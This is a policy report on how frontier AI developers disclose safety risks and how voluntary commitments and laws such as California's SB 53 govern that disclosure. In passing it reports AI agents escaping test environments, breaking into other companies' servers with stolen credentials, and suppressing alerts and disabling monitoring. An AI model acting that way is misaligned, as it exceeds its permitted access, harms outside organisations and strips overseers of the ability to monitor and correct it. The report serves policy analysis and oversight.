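# AI Risk Disclosures and the Watchdogs Who Read Them

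## What AI developers disclose and how disclosure is meant to reduce risk

AI risk disclosure is the practice by which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, tell outsiders how they test those models for severe dangers and what they do about the dangers they find. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Much of this disclosure began voluntarily, but California has legally required part of it since 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, generally known as SB 53. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

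*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes aviation, healthcare and finance as precedents, since all three have had reporting rules for much longer than AI. The hope is that outsiders will read what a company discloses, notice when its conduct falls short, and impose consequences. Much has to go right for this to happen, because publishing a document does not by itself change the model it describes.

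### The three documents

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and mitigate severe risks. Many frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards, such as limits on access, closer monitoring or tighter security. Anthropic published an early framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Under one of its thresholds, as of early 2025, Anthropic promised a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

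A model report, also called a system card, model card or transparency report, accompanies a particular model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. In its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the company reported that it had added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A reader could trace the promise in Anthropic's framework through the warning to the added safeguards. But all of these statements came from Anthropic, so their consistency did not show that the tests were any good.

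An incident report describes something that went wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI publicly announced that one of its AI agents (a model set to carry out tasks on its own) had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). Other incident reports go to a government office. SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about certain serious events, which the law calls critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026).

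### Who reads them

Bommasani and colleagues give several reasons why governments benefit from disclosure. Agencies need to check the AI services they buy, legislatures need to know what developers already do before writing rules, and enforcement offices with small staffs need to know where to look first.

Watchdogs are bodies outside the company and the government that read disclosures and publicly report failures. Some of them score developers against common criteria. In 2024, 14 developers averaged 47 percent on the Foundation Model Transparency Index for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce them. These scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a reckless company could score well. Journalists report findings to people who don't read system cards. Academic researchers can criticise a company's method and, where they have access to the model,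 repeat a test.

Customers who build products on a model need to know which risks the developer has dealt with and which it has left to them. Investors have money at stake. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the attorney general asked the court to make the company give up profits from practices he called risky. Employees are in the best position to compare what a company discloses with what it does, but the company can punish them for speaking, so Bommasani and colleagues want legal protection for whistleblowers alongside any duty to publish.

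Researchers disagree about who should see what developers disclose. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs (the data, computing power and methods) only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to selected independent experts and to other developers that report. They worry about exposing trade secrets and about dangerous details reaching people who would use them. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which may explain some of the concern for commercial secrets. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often prioritize publication, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources. They too would withhold the details of a vulnerability until somebody can fix it. Under the Kolt proposal, journalists and others outside the approved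 groups would depend on whatever developers chose to publish.

### From a document to a changed practice

Disclosure reduces risk, if it does, through a chain of five links:

1. The company publishes information that is true and relevant.
2. A competent reader reads it.
3. The reader can compare it with something: a promise by the company, a legal rule or the conduct of a rival.
4. The finding reaches someone with leverage over the company, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer.
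5. The company changes its practice.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to block questions about dangerous viruses in any model that scores above 60 percent on a virology test, then releases a model that scores 70 without the block. Anyone can now ask the model about these viruses and get an answer, and disclosure could fail to change that in several ways. Outsiders won't know about the breach if the model report omits the score, or if the score is on page 140 and no one who understands virology reads that far. If the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards", a virologist who found the score would have no specific commitment to compare it with. Even if the breach were clear, she might report it on a blog that no regulator or editor reads. Or the state might take up the case and win a fine, which the company pays without changing the model. (SB 53 caps the penalty at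 $1 million per violation, for companies with revenues above $500 million a year.)

The chain leaves out the effect disclosure can have before release. A company that expects readers to catch it may add the block before then, so disclosure works without anyone making a finding. This effect leaves little trace, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

Kolt and colleagues foresaw two of the ways disclosure can fail. Developers may report wrong or incomplete information, by accident or on purpose. The government bodies that receive the reports may also lack the staff to analyse them or the means to respond, in which case even an honest report leads to no action.

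The Hugging Face affair illustrates how a disclosure can contribute to legal action. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its assurances about safety were deceptive. The Associated Press reported that he drew partly on the company's own later publications, including a disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. These are allegations, and the suit is an attempt to force OpenAI to change its conduct rather than proof that disclosure brings about such change. OpenAI had already promised more robust controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Some change was therefore under way before the suit, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of it came from public scrutiny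 and how much from the shock of the event.

The lawsuit may also discourage candour, because lawyers at other developers may conclude that a candid report would help a plaintiff. Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that disclosure could increase a company's exposure to liability, and that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggested safe harbours, which would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. This protection would strengthen the first link but, depending on how broadly a legislature drafted it, could remove some of the leverage that the fourth link needs.

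### Three goals of reporting

Kolt and colleagues set out three goals for reporting, and only one of them needs the whole chain.

The simplest way disclosure is meant to reduce risk is by making developers and officials aware of when and how AI systems fail. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use, not near misses, vulnerabilities or risks that a developer could foresee. A company that learned of a rival's near miss could quickly revise its own framework, without a regulator being involved or anyone being at fault.

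If outsiders can verify developers' safety claims, a careless company looks worse than a careful one and has a reason to spend more on precautions. But if only one company reports, its reputation suffers while its silent competitors keep theirs. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers commit together in advance to reporting, perhaps with each paying a deposit that it gets back in instalments as it reports in good faith.

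Their remaining goal is regulatory visibility. Officials cannot decide what to regulate, or hire the right people to do it, if they do not know what the technology can do. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out general-purpose models altogether, which Kolt and colleagues take as a sign of how little regulators knew. National security officials who received a report of a new hacking ability, for example, could ask for further tests. Disclosure for this purpose may lead to a different rule for the whole industry some years later without changing anything at the company that filed the report.

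### "Trust but verify"

The California Report bases its argument on this last use of disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. The working group published it on 17 June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify".

Governments have reason to trust developers, who know more about their models than anyone else does, and a state that ignored them would write poor rules. But governments also have reason to verify what developers say, because companies in other industries with the same advantage played down risks that their own research had found. By the 1950s there was solid evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one cautious line on the packet.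 ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies need not share those motives, but they argue that people with a commercial interest in a technology should not be the only ones who can see and control the assessment of its risks. They therefore want outside evaluation as well as publication.

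They also face more uncertainty than tobacco regulators did, because nobody yet knows how large some of the risks are. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Disclosure is proposed as a way around this, since a legislature that is unsure what to require can first require information, then use it to decide whether anything stricter is worthwhile. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a law that generates evidence about AI risks to inform later policies.

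Some scholars reply that this is likely to lead to "transparency washing", in which everyone pursues disclosure and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress. They recommend making disclosures public, so that more people can act on them, and having a concrete plan for who will analyse the information and what decisions will be based on it. That seems right, but the plan is the hard part, and a law can easily require publication without one.

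Another objection is that openness weakens security, exposes trade secrets or slows companies down. Bommasani and colleagues answer that the industry is so far from the best available trade-off that it could disclose more with little or no harm to these other interests. They strongly believe this but do not measure it. The index scores lend it some support, since companies that scored 31 percent on openness about mitigations could probably disclose some more information without harm.

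### From the first frameworks to the state laws

In the few months after Anthropic released its framework in September 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, since rescinded, requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government, and the British government asked leading companies for their safety practices and published them. In 2024 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which also emphasized public transparency. After SB 1047 was vetoed that September, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about the bill agreed on disclosure. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they wrote that disclosure had less downside than other regulation and a better chance of wide support.

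California's legislators took much the same view. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report came out, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was rewriting SB 53 around its recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. By October 2026, three states had such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

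After OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend stronger rules, including independent verification of safety frameworks and a wider definition of reportable incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues had envisaged roughly this order, with information first and stricter rules afterwards, but the push came from break-ins rather than routine paperwork. In November a panel of experts recommended that the state license independent auditors and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). By early December Newsom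 was planning an executive order to let agencies start work on new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

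## Choosing between voluntary commitments and legal duties

Before requiring companies to disclose their safety work, a state's legislators might ask whether the companies would do so anyway. In 1981 two economists, writing separately, argued that under certain conditions sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell. Good sellers gain by proving their quality, and once they do, nearly all the others gain by doing the same. AI companies meet only some of those conditions, and their promises to governments since 2023 provide a rough test of the argument.

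### Why silence should give a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, but he can be vague or keep quiet. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

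Suppose AI companies range evenly from 0 to 100 in the quality of their safety work, each can prove its score for free, and customers pay more for a safer product. Customers at first assume that a silent company scores 50, the average, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The companies still silent now average 25, and once customers realise this, those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. Customers' estimate of a silent company then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and after seven rounds only companies that score below 1 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling.

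Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where many sellers compete, but found it remarkable that it also held for a monopolist, such as a company first to market with a new product. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for what he called a persuasion game. A salesman or a regulated firm holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, but not misreport it. If communication costs nothing, a buyer or regulator who can detect withholding assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm does best to reveal everything.

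If this holds, a government needs a law against lying but not one requiring disclosure. Grossman drew that distinction, and he assumed that sellers were truthful partly to see what a disclosure law would add.

### Where the unravelling stops

The unravelling argument holds only if disclosure costs little, outsiders can verify the claims, and readers treat silence as bad news. Even a modest cost keeps some companies silent. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, the unravelling stops at 20, and companies below that stay silent. Those companies average 10, so a company at 20 would spend 10 points to raise its value by 10 and would gain nothing.

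Readers must also know that the company has something to withhold. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* covers the case in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with inconclusive results. Suppose half of the companies in the example have never run the relevant test, and outsiders can't tell which half. Companies that ran it and scored below about 41 will stay silent, because the untested companies (average 50) and the low scorers (average about 21) together average 41. AI developers choose which tests to run, and outsiders reading a model report usually have no list of the tests it omits.

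Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the assumption about sceptical readers with a simple game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

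In the numerical example, suppose half of the customers keep valuing silence at 50, the other half reason as Grossman expects, and the price is the average of their valuations. The unravelling then stops at 33, and the worst third of companies never disclose. Experts who read model reports for a living may be more sceptical than the players in the experiment. But feedback on severe risks is rare, so a customer who wrongly trusts a silent developer may never learn of the mistake.

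Claims about AI safety are harder to verify than claims about apples. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his work on ulcers. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can easily check that. A developer's statement that its safeguards are robust is similarly hard to check. For such products, Grossman proposes a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could in principle promise compensation if its model helped someone carry out an attack, but the damage might be hard to trace to the model and might exceed what the company could pay.

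A more basic difficulty is that the buyers in Grossman's example receive the apples themselves, so they have a reason to care about what the seller doesn't disclose. A firm that buys a chatbot for its help desk is hardly worse off than anyone else if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay a silent developer less. Without that penalty, the unravelling may never start. Insurers and investors who fear lawsuits have more reason to care, though probably less than the public does.

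### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, reward people who report flaws, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to report publicly on capabilities and safety.

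*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if the team found enough public evidence, so a promise kept without telling anyone scored zero. Rational buyers in Grossman's model would treat silence in much the same way.

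The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

Two of the indicators come close to directly testing the unravelling argument. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Customers shop for capability, so every company had a reason to disclose it. Only five companies, including most of the leading developers, reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others build few models of their own and may have had less to report, but that doesn't explain the omission by Microsoft, which came fourth overall.

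Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results, because the abstract scores Palantir at zero and the results give it full marks. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could help thieves. That defence is weaker for rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34 percent, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

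High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got their points automatically. Some promises were so vague that almost any effort counted. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

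Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The White House did not set up a way to monitor what companies did. Outsiders could not rely on the companies' own accounts either. Meta claimed to have met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public.

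They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit each company's role in the industry, and include a public progress report, for example after six months.

### Seoul and Hiroshima

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced on 21 May 2024 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came closer to this standard. The 16 original signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The deadline was a summit in France in early 2025. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

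By March 2025 at least 11 companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All but one of the 11, Magic, were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty attached, though not all of it was due to the summit, since Anthropic had published its framework eight months earlier.

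Each company largely decided what went into its framework. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds for severe risk. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) describes two exceptions to the transparency they promised. A company could withhold information that might increase risks, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. No outside body oversees these exceptions, so each company decides when they apply.

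In 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through their Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments include risk management and transparency reporting, but Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign it the way they signed the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. This makes their answers easier to compare, which helps with one weakness of the White House commitments. But the answers are still the companies' own accounts, and a company with an embarrassing answer can decline to take part.

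### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments at several companies, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should:

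1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
4. give a committee of independent board members the job of receiving the reports and seeing that the company fixes any problems.

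The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised outside red-teaming but no outside check on whether their controls worked. But the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick an auditor and agree on the terms. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Outsiders could therefore have little evidence of what companies did after signing, as Wang and colleagues found with the 2023 commitments.

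The accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility that these would later become law.

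### When to rely on promises

Voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than laws. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, almost two and a half years before California's disclosure law took effect. Companies can also try different methods and use the same one in several countries. As Wang and colleagues point out, they can write for a purpose other than limiting their legal risk. The people who run the tests are also better placed than legislators to know which results are meaningful. Voluntary commitments can also outlast government rules. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but nobody formally undid the White House commitments.

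The main argument for legal duties is that voluntary schemes don't reach every company. Customers can avoid a developer with poor disclosure, but that doesn't protect the public if the developer's model helps someone release a pathogen. For this sort of risk, the least careful company matters more than the average one, and it has the most to gain from staying silent. A voluntary scheme can even make matters worse if a company signs up without changing its practices and people assume it has changed them.

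Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, makes this argument in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all adopted safety frameworks by then, but any of them could stop making its disclosures as models became more powerful. Anthropic therefore wanted a law requiring the largest developers to make these disclosures. It opposed detailed government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

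Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require developers to publish a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it and certify that they are complying. They would also have to publish a system card with each new model. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details from either document if they briefly justified each omission, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Small companies would be exempt, and Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would have 30 days to fix them.

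The proposal also includes the law against lying that Grossman took for granted. It would bar developers from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about whether they followed their frameworks. Anthropic argues that existing whistleblower protections would then apply, since an employee who exposed such a lie would be reporting a breach of the law.

Anthropic has an interest in the proposal because it already published a framework and system cards, so the law would require little change from it and would bind rivals that published less. The proposal is also lenient in places. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against their developers' and users' intentions, but not cyberattacks that a person directs. Companies would certify their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The 30-day period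 may let a company that has broken its promise avoid a penalty by fixing the problem after someone notices.

None of this makes the basic argument wrong, and the evidence from the White House commitments supports it. Voluntary disclosure is probably enough where customers want the information for their own use, as they do with capabilities, and it is a sensible start where nobody yet knows what a good report looks like. Neither reason justifies letting a frontier developer choose whether to publish any account of how it tests for severe risks. By 2025 several companies had shown that they could publish one, but their disclosures had not led the rest to follow. Wang and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory schemes work better, so this judgement rests more on incentives than on results.

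A legal duty to publish would still leave companies free to lower their own standards. Anthropic's proposal would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer can change it, so a company could weaken a promise and still comply with the law. Anthropic softened a pledge to pause development when it revised its own framework in February 2026. To prevent such changes, legislators would have to write some of the promises into law, and would risk requiring tests that are out of date within months.

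## Drafting a legal duty to disclose

Legislators who want to stop companies from quietly dropping their safety promises can write the standards themselves, or let each company write its own and then enforce them. California's SB 53 lets companies write their own. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, and the European Union combined a short set of legal duties with a longer code of practice. Each law also specifies which companies it covers, what they must publish and when, what they must tell only the government, and how soon they must report an accident.

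### Four laws side by side

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year after SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the replacement text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), follows SB 53 closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

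The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps they can take to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories and notes that Meta declined to sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
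|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue that triggers full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
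| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Model report | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release; summaries machine-readable | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer; the state can add rules | The developer; outside auditors check compliance | The Code sets minimums; non-signatories must show adequate alternatives |
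| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |

### Which companies to cover

The three states use the same two tests. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Companies that only build products on someone else's model have none, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance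 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Under SB 53, a start-up with a large enough model but little revenue has to publish only a basic report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or test results. The law's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the start-up even for skipping the basic report. Illinois copied this limit on who can be penalized.

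California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Sparing small companies makes sense while the richest developers also have the most dangerous models. But SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

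A company can estimate computing power before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If a developer found a more efficient method and trained an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's rules would cover it and none of the three state laws would. Outsiders also usually can't check the figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Only the legislature can adopt the changes, though an earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

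The laws also limit which dangers count. In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
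- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A criminal gang that directs a model through each step of a hack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the hack does. The EU Code covers offensive cyber capabilities more generally, as well as harmful manipulation, which the states leave out.

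### What to publish and when

In each of the three states, a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover ten topics. These include how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside evaluators. They also include how it protects model weights, responds to incidents, and makes sure its staff follow the framework. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

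The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A developer must publish the model report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card that includes this information is enough. Because the report can come out on the day of release, outsiders may get no chance to object before customers start using the model.

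The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier for watchdogs to compare many reports. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to summarise the assessments they made under their frameworks, but oddly, it doesn't require them to have a framework until January 2028. Most of them will already have one for California.

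New York and Illinois also make large developers register. In New York they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois requires renewal every year. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, but not safety. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed one, which SB 53 does not provide for. Watchdogs will at least be able to see from the lists which companies accept that the law applies to them.

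### What only the government sees

The state laws require a developer to publish a model report only when it releases the model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party for use. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" and tell the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the new schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider asking New York to agree to less frequent summaries.

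The public can't see these summaries. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. Incident reports are confidential too, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. Each state will give its legislature and governor an annual report with the incident details anonymised and combined, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

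The legislature's reason was that incident reports and internal assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is persuasive for an unfixed security flaw, but much less so a year later. None of the three laws sets a date for making the reports public. A watchdog who learns of an accident from a former employee will have no direct way to find out whether the company reported it. The only reader is then someone with leverage over the company, the fourth link in the chain from disclosure to changed practice.

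The EU gives the public even less information. Signatories to the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator can therefore demand more detail than a company would put on its website, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to read it well.

### Making a company keep its own promises

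SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law lets the developer decide which level of ability is dangerous, which tests measure it and which safeguards follow. But once the developer has published these choices, ignoring them breaks the law, and the state can seek a fine.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it. Large developers are also barred from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

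This lets companies improve their methods without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. It also means a company can no longer quietly abandon a promise, because it must either publish the change with a reason or risk a penalty for breaking the promise.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, because a weak promise is easier to keep than a strong one. Suppose one company promises 20 working days of outside testing before every release, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model after five days of outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A competent lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second company's wording.

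Several things discourage companies from writing a vague framework. The framework has to address all ten topics, and the public can compare it with those of rivals. A company also can't make up for a vague framework with confident advertising, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything it says about catastrophic risk. But these pressures are modest. The Assembly committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so a company that does little might comply by honestly saying so.

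The rule on changes leaves another gap. A developer could loosen its framework, release a model under the new version the next day, and publish the change up to 30 days later. The state might argue that an unpublished framework doesn't count, and a court might agree, but the text doesn't settle the question. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would have been simple and put little burden on companies.

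New York's version is slightly stronger. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. The more important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act, a general power that California doesn't give its agencies. The department could, for instance, decide that "where appropriate" isn't detailed enough. How much this power matters depends on whether the department uses it.

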